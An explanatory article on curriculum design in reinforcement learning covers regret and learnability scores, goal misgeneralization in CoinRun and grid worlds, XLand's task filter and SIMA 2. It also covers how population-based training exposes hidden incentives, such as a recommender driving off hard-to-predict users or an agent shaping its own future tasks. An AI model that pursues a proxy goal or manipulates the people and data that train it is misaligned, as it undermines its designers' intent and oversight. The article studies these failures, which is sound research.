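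Both estimates can be wrong when the network's prediction is wrong. Suppose the agent always solves a level but the network predicts 0.6. PVL and MaxMC are then both 0.4, although the regret is zero. On another level, the agent succeeds half the time and the network correctly predicts 0.5. PVL is 0.25 there, so a teacher using PVL would rank the mastered level higher.

Rutherford and colleagues found a problem of this kind in JaxNav, a simulation in which a robot with a range sensor must reach a target. They sorted 2,500 levels into ten equal groups by a trained agent's success rate and measured MaxMC and PVL on each level. MaxMC had no correlation with learnability and rose slightly with the success rate. PVL was weakly correlated with learnability, but it varied so much that mastered levels often scored as high as levels the agent solved about half the time. On solvable levels, true regret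 falls as the success rate rises, so a teacher using an estimate that rises with the success rate will favour levels the agent has already mastered.

Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the value network predicts returns badly because the robot sees so little of its surroundings. The regret estimates seem to be at fault, since true regret worked well as a score wherever they could compute it. Their own method measures success directly. By default, the agent plays 5,000 random levels and the algorithm keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability. Half of each training batch comes from these levels, and the other half is random. After 50 updates, the algorithm selects again. This method outperformed domain randomization, PLR and ACCEL in four sets of environments.

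### Regret, learnability and learning progress

Discussions of curricula often treat these three measures as one, because all of them are low on mastered levels. They come apart elsewhere. The table assumes a reward of 1 for success and no discounting:

| Level | Success rate | Best possible | Regret | Learnability | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half solved | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | depends on the learner |
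| Nearly mastered | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.09 | depends on the learner |
| Mastered | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Solvable, but never yet solved | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 until the first successes |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Success purely a matter of luck | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.16 | 0 |

Regret compares the agent with the best possible policy, learnability depends only on the agent's current success rate, and learning progress compares the agent with itself at another time. Only regret distinguishes an impossible level from one the agent could solve but never has. A teacher needs outside knowledge to make this distinction, such as a second agent's results or an exact solution.

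Rutherford and colleagues justify learnability as a prediction of progress. They treat the success rate p as the chance that the agent can learn from an episode, and 1 − p as the room for improvement, so p(1 − p) is the expected improvement. Earlier work they cite proved this for two simple kinds of learner. The last row of the table shows how the prediction can fail.

### Regret that no policy can remove

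Regret can also stay high on levels where the agent has nothing left to learn. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent. The goal is on the left in one and on the right in the other. The correct turn earns 1 and the wrong turn −1. An agent that turns at random has an expected return of 0, so its regret is 1 on both mazes. No policy can get its worst-case regret below 1. For example, an agent that always turns left has a regret of 0 on one maze and 2 on the other.

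Suppose the other levels are ordinary mazes with a reward of 0.9. Regret on them cannot exceed 0.9, even if the agent fails every time. A teacher that always picks the level with the highest regret will therefore keep choosing the T-mazes, and the agent may never learn to solve the ordinary ones. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation.

Beukman and colleagues propose solving the problem in rounds. Once the teacher and agent have settled on the T-mazes, the agent's behaviour stays fixed in every situation that can arise there. The teacher then looks for the highest regret among the remaining levels, and the agent learns those without changing its fixed behaviour. This repeats until the teacher has used every level. They prove that the method keeps the original limit on worst-case regret, and that no round can raise the worst regret on the remaining levels. Their algorithm, ReMiDi,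 significantly outperformed standard regret-based training in environments with a lot of irreducible regret.

Scoring levels by learnability would not solve the problem, because the T-mazes would get the maximum score, like problems on which a language model can only guess. A teacher that measured learning progress accurately would switch to other levels.

### When a capable agent pursues the wrong goal

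A policy can keep its skills in new situations but pursue a goal other than the intended one. This is called goal misgeneralization, and it can happen even when the reward is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated it in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent dodges obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still ran skilfully to the end and generally ignored the coin. Going right had earned the same reward as going to the coin and was apparently easier to learn.

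Changing the training levels can correct this without changing the reward. When the coin was in a random place in just 2% of training levels, agents went for it far more reliably. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) placed the coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level, and the agent then found coins everywhere. Other kinds of variety may not help. The original CoinRun agents had trained on many different layouts, but the coin was at the end of the level in all of them.

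Langosco and colleagues also found that an agent can come to pursue a means for its own sake. In their keys-and-chests game, the agent collects keys in a maze, uses one key to open each chest, and is rewarded only for opening chests. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so almost every key was worth collecting. In the test levels, which had twice as many keys as chests, the agents made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless and the delay reduced their discounted return. Some spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the inventory display.

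Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents tend to learn a proxy goal when it correlates with reward in training and is simpler or offers more frequent feedback than the real goal. Collecting keys fits this description because the agent picks up a key before every reward. On Turner's account of reward, the rewards for opening chests would also have strengthened the agent's tendency to collect keys.

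### Two theorems about rare levels

Regret-based training might correct such goals, since a policy with the wrong goal has high regret on levels where pursuing that goal earns much less reward than the policy could have earned. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) tests this idea in theory and experiment, and is the most direct evidence that the choice of levels can determine which goal a policy pursues.

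They start with a true goal R and a proxy goal R̃. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. Training on such a level can never discourage perfect pursuit of the proxy. A level is C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than C short of the best true return:

$$\exists\,\pi \in \arg\max_{\pi'} J^{\tilde R}(\pi';\ell) \quad \text{with} \quad J^{R}(\pi;\ell) < \max_{\pi'} J^{R}(\pi';\ell) - C$$

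In CoinRun, a level with the coin at the right-hand end is non-distinguishing for the proxy "go right", and most levels with the coin elsewhere are distinguishing. Distinguishing levels make up a share α of training and a larger share β of deployment, and all other levels are assumed to be non-distinguishing. Since real training is imperfect, the theorems allow any policy within ε of the optimum.

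The theorem about average return covers ordinary training on a fixed mixture of levels, with returns between 0 and 1. If α ≤ ε, then at least one policy within the tolerance pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment and satisfies

$$J^R(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{deploy}}) < \max_{\pi'} J^R(\pi';\Lambda_{\text{deploy}}) - \beta C$$

where Λ<sub>deploy</sub> is the mixture of levels in deployment. Suppose 1% of training levels are distinguishing and the tolerance is 2%. A policy that always pursues the proxy loses nothing on the other 99% and at most 1 on each distinguishing level. Its average loss is at most 0.01, which is within the tolerance of 0.02. If 90% of deployment levels are distinguishing and C is 0.5, the same policy falls more than 0.45 short of the best return.

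The theorem about regret covers training that minimises the agent's regret on the worst mixture of levels a teacher could choose. Any policy within ε of the optimum for that objective satisfies

$$J^R(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{deploy}}) \ge \max_{\pi'} J^R(\pi';\Lambda_{\text{deploy}}) - \varepsilon$$

Because the policy can see the whole level, some policy is optimal on every level and has zero regret. A policy within ε of this optimum has regret of at most ε on the worst mixture, and therefore at most ε in deployment, which cannot be worse than the worst mixture. In the example, the loss in deployment is at most 0.02. The policy that always pursues the proxy is not within ε of the optimum, because a teacher could give it only distinguishing levels, where its regret would exceed 0.5.

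The theorem about average return shows only that ordinary training can end with the wrong goal. How often it does depends on which goals are easy for the network to learn, which the theorem does not model. The theorem about regret assumes that the teacher can find or build distinguishing levels and that the reward is reliable on them. If the teacher is imperfect, the guarantee weakens in proportion. The guarantee also limits only how much return the policy loses, so a habit that lowers return by less than ε could survive.

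### Cheese, dishes and keys

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theory in three grid worlds where a simulated mouse moves through a 13-by-13 maze. In Cheese in the Corner, the mouse earns a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, which is usually in the top left corner, and the proxy goal is to go to that corner. In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese is usually on a dish placed anywhere in the maze, and the proxy goal is to go to the dish. Keys and Chests usually has 3 keys and 10 chests, but its distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests.

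They compared domain randomization with robust PLR and ACCEL, using the same reward, network design and number of policy-update steps for every method. The share of distinguishing levels ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with additional runs at 0% and 100%. To estimate regret, the teacher compared the agent's latest average return on a level with either the agent's best past return there or the true maximum, which the researchers calculated exactly. The estimate using past returns was the practical one, and the one using the true maximum stood in for better estimates in the future.

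After training, the researchers tested the agents on distinguishing levels:

| Grid world | Share at which domain randomization led to the right goal | Results of regret-based training |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | about 10% | right goal with every method at 1%, and with some below that |
| Cheese on a Dish | about 1% | right goal at some shares where domain randomization failed |
| Keys and Chests | about 10% | right goal at lower shares with exact regret, but ACCEL did worse than domain randomization with the practical estimate |

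ACCEL with exact regret was highly robust in all three worlds, even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing. Agents that failed on distinguishing levels still did well on the ordinary ones and collected a lot of proxy reward, so they had kept their skills and were pursuing the wrong goal. In most cases, the regret-based teachers greatly increased the share of distinguishing levels in training.

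Longer training did not substitute for good selection. In Cheese on a Dish, agents trained with domain randomization gradually learned the right goal at a share of 0.1% when training continued beyond 200 million steps. At lower shares, they still performed worse after 1.5 billion steps than agents trained with most of the regret-based methods did after 200 million.

The outcome also depended on how easy the proxy was to see. The agent's input normally contained six copies of the dish's position and one of the cheese's. When the researchers included only one copy of each, all the methods were fairly robust. Extra copies of the dish's position made domain randomization much more likely to produce agents that sought the dish, but had little effect on the regret-based methods.

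Regret-based training still failed in several cases:

- **No distinguishing levels to find.** PLR can only replay levels that its generator has produced. The main version of ACCEL could move walls but not the cheese, so it could not create distinguishing levels either. A version with unrestricted edits produced the right goal even when the generator supplied no distinguishing levels at all.
- **A misleading estimate.** In Keys and Chests, an agent that wastes time on keys may never have opened more than one of the three chests. Its best past return is then 1, and if its latest average is also 1, the practical estimate of regret is zero, although the true figure is close to 2. ACCEL's edits seem to have made this error worse.
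- **Blind spots.** In Cheese in the Corner, some agents that did well overall still failed when the cheese was in particular places.

The researchers also tried a teacher that minimised the agent's return. In most runs of Cheese in the Corner, about 80% of the levels in this teacher's buffer were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of ordinary random levels. The agents it trained did badly even on levels where the cheese was in the corner.

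### Could learning become the proxy?

The experiments with coins, cheese and keys did not test whether an agent can acquire a preference for information or skill in the same way, so the following argument is an inference from their results. Like a key, information is often needed to get reward. If every difficult training level requires the agent to search or practise first, searching and practising will regularly precede success, and the agent might keep doing them when they no longer help. It would then have a disposition to seek capability, even though neither it nor its teacher had been rewarded for learning progress.

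Suppose cheese lies behind one of two doors, and the agent may open only one. A sign shows which door is right, but reading it requires a detour of 50 steps. At a discount factor of 0.999 per step, as in the mouse experiments, the detour reduces the reward by about 5%. Guessing earns 0.5 on average and reading the sign earns about 0.95, so the agent should read it. In other levels, the cheese is visible and the agent does not need the sign. A policy that always reads the sign is optimal in the hidden-cheese levels but loses about 0.05 in the others, so only the levels with visible cheese distinguish it from an optimal policy.

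A habit like this, which loses little reward, is hard to correct with ordinary training. If visible-cheese levels make up 1% of the mixture, the habit lowers the average return by only 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005. With a tolerance of 0.02, it could survive even if these levels made up 40%, since 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02. The theorem's condition α ≤ ε covers proxies that lose up to the whole reward, and proxies that lose less can survive at much larger shares.

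A teacher that drops mastered levels could remove the correction entirely. The agent would probably master the visible-cheese levels early. Their learnability and learning progress would then fall to zero, and the teacher would stop assigning them. A filter for tasks of suitable difficulty, like the one in DeepMind's XLand, might also drop them. If the agent later began to read every sign, it would still find all the visible cheese, only more slowly. Its success rate would stay at 100%, so a teacher that measured success would not bring these levels back. A teacher that measured absolute progress in discounted return could detect the drop from 1 to 0.95 if it still tested these levels occasionally, but the signal would disappear once the return settled at 0.95.

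Regret would stay at 0.05 as long as the agent kept making the detour. After the agent had learned the harder levels, a teacher that chose levels with the highest regret could return to the level with the visible cheese, and training there would discourage the detour. In practice, the regret estimate would have to account for the shorter route. An estimate based on past returns could do so if the agent had once gone straight to the cheese on that level and the teacher had kept a record of that return.

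But the hidden-cheese levels also have regret that no policy can remove. A policy that went straight to the right door would earn 1, while an agent that has to read the sign first earns at most 0.95. Its regret there is also 0.05, so always reading the sign already gives the lowest possible worst-case regret. Regret stagnation could then happen again, with the teacher choosing only hidden-cheese levels and never returning to the others.

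Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend their theorem to agents that cannot see the whole level. The loss in deployment is at most ε + g, where g is the difference between the irreducible regret of the worst mixture and that of the deployment mixture. In this example, g is 0.05 if the cheese is always visible in deployment, so the theorem does not rule out the unnecessary detours. The guarantee is therefore weaker where agents need to seek information. The repair by Beukman and colleagues would work here, because it would keep the agent's behaviour on the hidden-cheese levels fixed and then minimise regret on the visible-cheese levels, where the best policy ignores the sign.

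An agent that reads every sign might only have learned to approach signs, just as an agent in Schmidhuber's example might only learn to open red boxes. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn simple proxies, and a sign is simpler to recognise than an opportunity to learn. A general preference for opportunities to learn would be more likely if useful information came in many forms during training, such as maps, switches and unfamiliar tools, with no visible feature in common.

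An experiment could test this by training agents on such a mixture, with visible-cheese levels making up 0%, 1% or 10% of it. Some teachers would select levels by learnability and others by regret, with domain randomization for comparison. The researchers would then freeze the policies and test them with the cheese in plain sight and an unfamiliar kind of information source nearby. A detour to that source would reduce the agent's reward and reveal nothing useful for the task. If agents made the detour mainly after training without visible-cheese levels, the choice of levels would have produced the preference, since all the agents were trained with the same reward.

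## XLand and its task filter

DeepMind's XLand experiment combined reinforcement learning, a filter for training tasks and selection among whole agents in one system. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes how DeepMind trained agents in XLand to play games they had never encountered before.

XLand is a simulated 3D space in which a program generates the tasks. Each task combines a world, a game and one or two co-players. The world is a landscape of floors and ramps, with starting positions for the players and for movable objects such as cubes and spheres. The game gives each player a goal made of simple relations, such as "hold a purple sphere, or see the opponent while standing on the orange floor". The co-players are other agents, and no player can see another's goal.

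An episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes of play. A player earns a reward of 1 on each step when the world's state satisfies its goal, so its return is at most 900. The agent receives an image from its own viewpoint, a signal from whatever it is holding and a description of its goal. It does not observe the reward, so it has to judge from the image whether it has succeeded.

### Three nested loops

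The innermost loop is reinforcement learning, which updates an agent's weights every few seconds to raise its expected return on its current tasks. The agent's network has a memory that summarises the episode so far. The network also separately estimates the reward each option in the goal would bring, so the agent can switch when a better one comes into view.

A second loop, called population-based training, changes the tasks over hours. Several agents train in parallel, each with its own filter and thresholds. From time to time, the system compares two agents on a set of validation tasks. If one does at least as well on every measure and better on at least one, the system replaces the other agent's weights and thresholds with copies of the better agent's, then changes the copied thresholds slightly at random. This copying can spread traits that no reward reinforced.

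The outermost loop takes days. A new generation of agents learns partly by imitating the best agent of the previous generation, which also joins the pool of co-players. New agents imitate it only on steps that follow a step without reward, so they copy mainly what the older agent does while it is still trying to reach its goal.

### Three tests for a task

Before an agent trains on a proposed task x, the agent and a control policy each play it ten times. The control policy chooses its actions at random. The agent trains on the task only if the results meet three conditions:

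$$\Pr[R_\pi(x) > m_s] < m_{\text{solved}}$$

$$\Pr[R_\pi(x) > R_{\text{cont}}(x) + m_{>}] > m_{>\text{cont}}$$

$$\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{cont}}(x)] < m_{\text{cont}}$$

R<sub>π</sub> is the agent's return and R<sub>cont</sub> is the control policy's. The condition with m<sub>s</sub> removes tasks that the agent already does well. The condition with m<sub>></sub> requires the agent to beat random play by a margin, which removes tasks that are still too hard. The last condition removes tasks on which random actions are good enough.

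Stooke and colleagues illustrate the ceiling with m<sub>s</sub> = 450 and m<sub>solved</sub> = 0.1. The share of returns above 450 must be below 0.1, so one such return in ten episodes is enough to reject the task. Their example margin is m<sub>></sub> = 2 with m<sub>>cont</sub> = 0.9, so the agent has to beat random play by more than 2 in all ten episodes. Random play must have an average return below 5 in their example.

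Suppose an agent has to stay near a purple cube, and its ten returns are 20, 35, 50, 80, 110, 150, 210, 260, 330 and 420. The random policy scores 0 eight times, 4 once and 12 once. None of the agent's returns exceeds the ceiling of 450. Its worst return, 20, beats the best random return, 12, by more than the required margin of 2, so every episode meets that margin. The random policy's average of 1.6 is also under the limit, so the agent trains on the task. If the agent later scores 500 in one of ten episodes, the filter rejects the task.

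Ten episodes give a rough estimate of how often an agent scores above 450. An agent with a 5% chance of doing so in each episode satisfies the ceiling, but it will stay below 450 in all ten episodes only 60% of the time (0.95<sup>10</sup>). If the chance is 20%, the task should fail, but it will still pass about 11% of the time.

The thresholds at the start of training were much looser than these samples. The filter rejected a task as too easy only if the agent scored above 375 in all ten episodes, and the agent needed to beat random play by more than 7.5 in only one episode. Population-based training then adjusted the thresholds, since one that helps a beginner may hold back a more skilled agent.

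### What the filter measures

This filter compares the agent with random play at a single point in training, so it selects tasks for suitable difficulty rather than for learning progress. The paper's abstract mentions the "learning progress" of an agent, but there the phrase refers to how capable the agent becomes overall. DeepMind's summary for general readers, *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), accurately describes the tasks as "neither too hard nor too easy".

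A task can pass a difficulty filter even after the agent has stopped improving on it. Suppose the agent scores about 200 on a task because the object it needs is often out of reach, as with the jungle planks in Minecraft. It easily beats random play but never gets near 450, so the filter will keep accepting the task as long as the thresholds stay the same, although the agent has nothing more to learn from it.

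A random policy behaves roughly like an untrained agent, so an agent's margin over random play reflects everything it has learned since training began. This margin stays large after the agent stops learning, whereas learning progress would fall to zero.

Stooke and colleagues suggest an "interesting alternative" in which the agent's own past policy serves as the control, so the filter would measure whether the agent had recently improved or got worse at a task. On the task with the unreachable object, the old and new policies would both score about 200, so the filter would reject the task for lack of a margin. If the agent's return had risen from 40 to 200, the task could pass. A drop from 200 to 40 would fail the margin condition as written, so a designer who wanted the agent to practise forgotten skills would have to add the opposite comparison. Even with that addition, progress would be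 used only to choose the agent's training tasks.

The process that supplied the worlds also selected them by difficulty. It trained an agent to find one particular object and kept a world only if the agent succeeded in at least 1 but fewer than 50 of 100 episodes.

### Rewards in the five generations

Stooke and colleagues trained five generations and changed the reward after the second:

| Generations | What the agent earned reward for | Measure for copying one agent over another |
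|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | each change between meeting and not meeting the goal | participation, the share of tasks with any task reward |
| 3 to 5 | each step spent meeting the goal | scores at the 10th, 20th and 50th percentiles |

They call the reward in the first two generations self reward-play:

$$r^{\text{srp}}_t = |r_t - r_{t-1}|$$

Here r<sub>t</sub> is the ordinary task reward, which is 1 if the world state satisfies the goal and 0 if not. Suppose the goal is to hold a purple sphere. Over eight steps, the agent picks the sphere up at step 3, drops it at step 6 and picks it up again at step 8. The task reward is 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, for a total of 4. Self reward-play gives 1 at steps 3, 6 and 8, for a total of 3. An agent that picked the sphere up at step 3 and kept holding it would get 6 in task reward but only 1 in self reward-play.

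The discount factor also drops to zero at each change, so the agent's return depends only on how soon the next change comes. At the usual discount factor of 0.99, a change 10 steps away is worth 0.90 and one 100 steps away is worth 0.37. This encourages the agent to reach its goal quickly, then undo it quickly.

Self reward-play was meant to make agents explore. With ordinary task reward, an agent cannot see the reward, so it may end a rewarding state by moving objects without knowing it. This discourages it from touching anything. Self reward-play gives the agent a reason to act whether or not the current state is rewarding. Stooke and colleagues compare the method to asymmetric self-play, with a single agent playing Alice and Bob in turn.

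Like absolute learning progress, r<sub>t</sub> measures the size of a change, but the change is in the state of the world rather than in the learner. An agent that has mastered picking up and dropping a sphere can still earn 200 in its thousandth episode by doing both a hundred times. A reward for learning progress would have faded by then. Conversely, an agent that discovers how a sphere rolls down a ramp earns nothing unless the goal state also changes.

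Self reward-play therefore rewards the agent for changing things, and none of the five generations was rewarded for learning. The third generation earned only task reward, but it began by imitating an agent trained with self reward-play, specifically on steps that followed no reward. Later agents may have inherited a habit of disturbing objects whenever the goal is out of reach, though the experiments do not test this.

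### What the agents could do

Raw returns are hard to compare across XLand tasks because goals that take longer to reach leave less time to earn reward. Stooke and colleagues therefore divided each agent's score by an estimate of the best score a mixture of known agents could achieve. If that estimate is 400, an agent that earns 300 has a normalised score of 75%. They reported percentiles of these scores so that a few excellent results could not hide many failures. A 10th percentile of 82% means that the agent reaches at least 82% of the reference score on about 90% of the tasks.

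The test set had 11,746 tasks, with games and worlds that the agents had not met in training:

| Agent | Participation | 10th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best after generation 2 | 91% | 23% | 79% |
| Best after generation 5 | 95% | 82% | 112% |

The median can exceed 100% because the reference players for the test were fixed, and the new agent could beat them. DeepMind gives slightly lower figures for the final agent, with 94% participation and a median of 110%. The agent earned some reward on every test task that a human could solve. The remaining tasks were impossible, mostly because they required the agent to make a co-player hold an object or stand on a particular floor.

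The table also shows that after two generations of self reward-play, the agent reached its goal at least briefly on most tasks but was poor at staying there, as expected from a method that did not reward staying. Task reward in the later generations corrected this.

Removing the task filter lowered scores more than removing any other part in the later-stage comparison. After 20 billion steps, the 10th-percentile score was about 65% lower without it. Removing population-based training lowered the score by about 20%, and also replacing the specialised network with a simpler one lowered it by roughly another 30%. In a separate comparison of agents trained from scratch, the full method reached 84% participation after 16 billion steps, while an agent without the filter, self reward-play or its special discounting learned no meaningful policy. These results are strong evidence for choosing tasks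 by difficulty in a space this large, but they don't show whether a filter based on progress would have done better, because no run used one.

The accepted tasks changed as the agents improved. From the third generation onward, co-players became stronger, games became more competitive and goals could be met in fewer ways. Agents also had to change more relations between objects and players before they could earn any reward. The filter produced this sequence as the agents' skills grew, without anyone programming it.

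The researchers also wrote 42 tasks by hand, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag. The final agent averaged 585 out of 900. In one task, the agent had to keep a sphere off the floor at the bottom of a slope without holding it. The best fourth-generation agent lifted the sphere and dropped it, earning reward while it fell. The fifth-generation agent threw the sphere up the slope and blocked it with its body, often pinning it against a wall for the rest of the episode.

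The agent failed some hand-written tasks. When it had to cross a chasm, it fell in and could not get out; the training worlds had no such traps. It also failed to build several ramps in succession. The researchers then trained the agent on a selection of these tasks for another 100 million steps, which took about 30 minutes. Its average score rose from about 39% to 77% of the maximum of 900, while a new agent given the same training reached about 9%.

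### Trial and error with three cubes

The behaviour closest to a capability-seeking disposition is what Stooke and colleagues call experimentation. In their main example, the agent is in an open room with a black, a purple and a yellow cube. The goal is to have the black and yellow cubes near the purple one but not near each other, so the purple cube has to go in the middle. The agent first brings all three together. After about ten seconds it looks at them, then keeps rearranging them. At around 50 seconds it happens on the right layout, looks once more and stops.

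In another example, the agent has to reach a pyramid on an upper floor with no ramp, a situation that could not occur in training. It throws objects about until a slab lands against the upper floor, then freezes the slab with a gadget and climbs up. Stooke and colleagues suggest that the agent may be looking for a hidden ramp, or may have a habit of moving objects around when it does not know what to do. DeepMind also cautions that such behaviour often appears accidental, although it occurs consistently.

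The agent's weights were frozen, as the definition of a capability-seeking disposition requires, but the agent gave up no reward by experimenting. Every step earned zero until the cubes were in the right places, and moving them was the only way to earn anything, so an agent that pursued only reward would have done the same. It also stopped experimenting as soon as it succeeded, when continuing would have reduced its reward. The researchers could tell from the network's internal activity whether the agent was in a rewarding state, with a balanced accuracy of at least 80%. The agent had apparently learned to recognise success, which is enough to explain why it stopped.

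The paper does not report how often the agent repeated a failed layout, so it is unclear whether the agent even learned from its failed attempts. Suppose one of ten equally likely layouts is right. An agent that picks layouts at random and stops when it recognises success needs ten attempts on average, while one that remembers its failures and never repeats them needs 5.5. Both would look like experimentation in a single video.

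The agent failed another task, which suggests that the behaviour was a fairly narrow heuristic. In this task, it had to lead a co-player onto a particular floor. The co-player was programmed to follow the agent, but the agent could not see this goal and had to discover it by trying different movements and watching the response. It did not do this, though it learned to lead the co-player after the extra 30 minutes of training. An agent with a general tendency to seek useful information should have experimented with the co-player as well as with cubes.

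XLand's reward would allow a clean test of such a tendency because an agent that has already met its goal earns 1 per step and cannot earn more by exploring. If it regularly left that state for 50 steps to investigate an unfamiliar object, it would give up 50 units of reward each time for whatever it learned. In the cube puzzle, the agent did not have to choose between keeping a reward and exploring.

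The filter could nevertheless help preserve a habit of needless experimentation, much as a teacher that dropped the visible-cheese levels could preserve needless sign-reading. If the habit lowered an agent's return on an easy task from 850 to 800, the sample ceiling of 450 would exclude the task either way. Needless experiments would still reduce reward on the harder tasks the filter accepted, but some experimentation might be useful on many of those.

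One result suggests that the training tasks shaped how agents chose between options with similar rewards. In a test game, the agent could bring either of two equally distant spheres to a floor, while the co-player wanted one of them elsewhere. Later in training, agents more often chose the sphere the co-player did not want, although this did not necessarily raise their average return in that game. Stooke and colleagues attribute the change to the shifting mixture of training tasks. Avoiding strong opponents had probably increased reward in many of those tasks, and the agents then did the same where it made less difference. The experiment concerned conflict, so it does not show whether a preference for information could arise in the same way.

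### Task selection in SIMA 2

DeepMind's later agents include AdA (2023), which adapts to new tasks within an episode, and SIMA 2, which is based on the Gemini language model and plays commercial video games with a virtual keyboard and mouse. The SIMA Team (2025) first trained SIMA 2 on recordings of human play, then used reinforcement learning on tasks with a programmed check for success. People had suggested most of these tasks, and the researchers removed any that a human could not finish in time, so human ability limited their difficulty.

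In a further stage, SIMA 2 practises in new environments without human demonstrations. One Gemini model sets tasks that the agent can probably achieve from its current situation. Another scores a video of each attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. The agent then trains on its own scored attempts. The scoring rubric rewards completing the task and avoiding unnecessary actions, so a detour only to learn something would tend to lower the score.

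The SIMA Team notes that the task setter can track the agent's performance during an episode and favour tasks likely to bring learning progress. A language model would judge which tasks these are, whereas a bandit teacher uses measured differences. In the main experiment, the task setter used evaluation results to focus on the agent's weaker skills, such as using an unfamiliar crafting menu.

That experiment used ASKA, a Viking survival game that was not part of the earlier training. After practising there, the agent got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour while following people's instructions. On a separate, fixed set of tasks, the original agent succeeded at fewer than a quarter, while the trained agent scored above 50 on all of them. Its average score also exceeded that of experienced human players. But the same kind of Gemini scorer provided both the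 training signal and these results, so part of the gain may reflect behaviour that the scorer happens to rate highly.

The SIMA Team also trained the agent in city scenes generated by Genie 3, a model that produces interactive worlds. The agent then improved on most tasks in natural landscapes where it had not practised. Neither experiment separates the effect of choosing tasks for learning progress from the effect of practice in general.

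The task setter and the agent are separate models, unlike the proposer and solver in Absolute Zero. If a prompt led the task setter to choose tasks with high learning progress, learning progress would not become part of the agent's own reward.

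## Population-based training and incentives hidden from the agent

Population-based training copies all of a successful agent's weights, so all of its habits spread too, including those its own reward discouraged. XLand relied on such copying. Krueger and colleagues built small experiments to test whether copying can produce behaviour that the agent's own learning algorithm discourages. The experiments do not involve learning progress, but they isolate a mechanism by which selection among agents could favour it.

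### Incentives that are present but hidden

An incentive exists when a behaviour would raise performance, even if the learner does not pursue it. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive revealed if a learner with enough capacity and experience would come to show the behaviour more often than chance, and hidden otherwise. A learner may still fail to pursue a revealed incentive because of bad luck or too little training.

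Krueger and colleagues' main example is a news site that scores its recommender on how well it predicts users' clicks. The recommender could raise its score by predicting better or by driving away users whose clicks are hard to predict. Driving users away changes the system's own inputs, which Krueger and colleagues call auto-induced distributional shift. If each update considers only the present user, the recommender isn't rewarded for making tomorrow's audience more predictable, and the incentive to shape the audience stays hidden. Ordinary training hides an agent's incentive to influence its teacher in much the same way, because it drops the term for the agent's effect on its future tasks.

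This version of population-based training scores all the learners after each interval (a fixed number of steps) and copies the weights and settings of the best 20% to the worst 20%. It then makes small random changes to every learner's settings, such as the learning rate. Unlike most methods for tuning settings, which can influence the weights only indirectly, this outer loop selects among the weights themselves, many times in one run.

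### A short-sighted agent that cooperates

In the reinforcement learning test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action. Krueger and colleagues set the rewards as follows:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Whatever the agent did before, cooperating lowers its reward by 0.5 now and raises it by 1 on the next step. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step, while one that always defects earns −0.5. With a discount factor γ, cooperating once changes the agent's return by γ − 0.5, so ordinary training would reinforce cooperation for any γ above 0.5. Krueger and colleagues set γ to 0, which should make the agent ignore the next step and defect. The agent observes nothing, and its policy is a single number that determines how often it defects. It fails the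 test if it cooperates more often than it defects.

Learners trained with REINFORCE alone almost always passed. With copying, failures became more common as the population grew and the interval between copies shrank, and large populations with short intervals often failed. A large population is more likely to contain a few learners that cooperate a lot by chance, and a short interval gives the outer loop more opportunities to copy them before the gradient turns them into defectors.

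Copying had this effect even at an interval of one step, when the outer loop could not have added up rewards over time. The explanation lies in how the previous action and the present one are related. If the agent cooperated with probability q<sub>t−1</sub> on the last step and does so with probability q<sub>t</sub> now, its expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R_t] = q_{t-1} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,q_t - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

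The gradient with γ = 0 changes only q<sub>t</sub>, so it always pushes towards defection. Copying instead compares the rewards that different learners earn, and a learner that cooperates often now probably did so a step ago. If the probability of cooperating is q at both steps, the expected reward is (q − 1)/2. A learner that cooperates 80% of the time then earns −0.1 on average, and one that cooperates 20% of the time earns −0.4. Copying therefore favours the learner that gives up immediate reward for later reward, even though neither average includes any future reward.

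Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five agents that always cooperate and receive no gradient updates. One of them switches to defecting, earns 0.5 and is copied over another agent. On the next step, the original defector earns −0.5 because it is playing against its own earlier defection, while its copy earns 0.5. If the example continues with one replacement per step, both defectors soon earn −0.5 while the three cooperators still earn 0, so the cooperators' weights replace the defectors'. Each new cooperator earns −1 at first because it inherits its predecessor's defection, but the weights that replace it also come from a cooperator. After a few more steps, all five agents cooperate again.

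Krueger and colleagues separated the possible causes with two control experiments. In one, they replaced copying with an outer REINFORCE loop that maximised the sum of rewards over the interval. Learners then failed only when the interval was longer than one step, so the longer horizon is enough to reveal the incentive.

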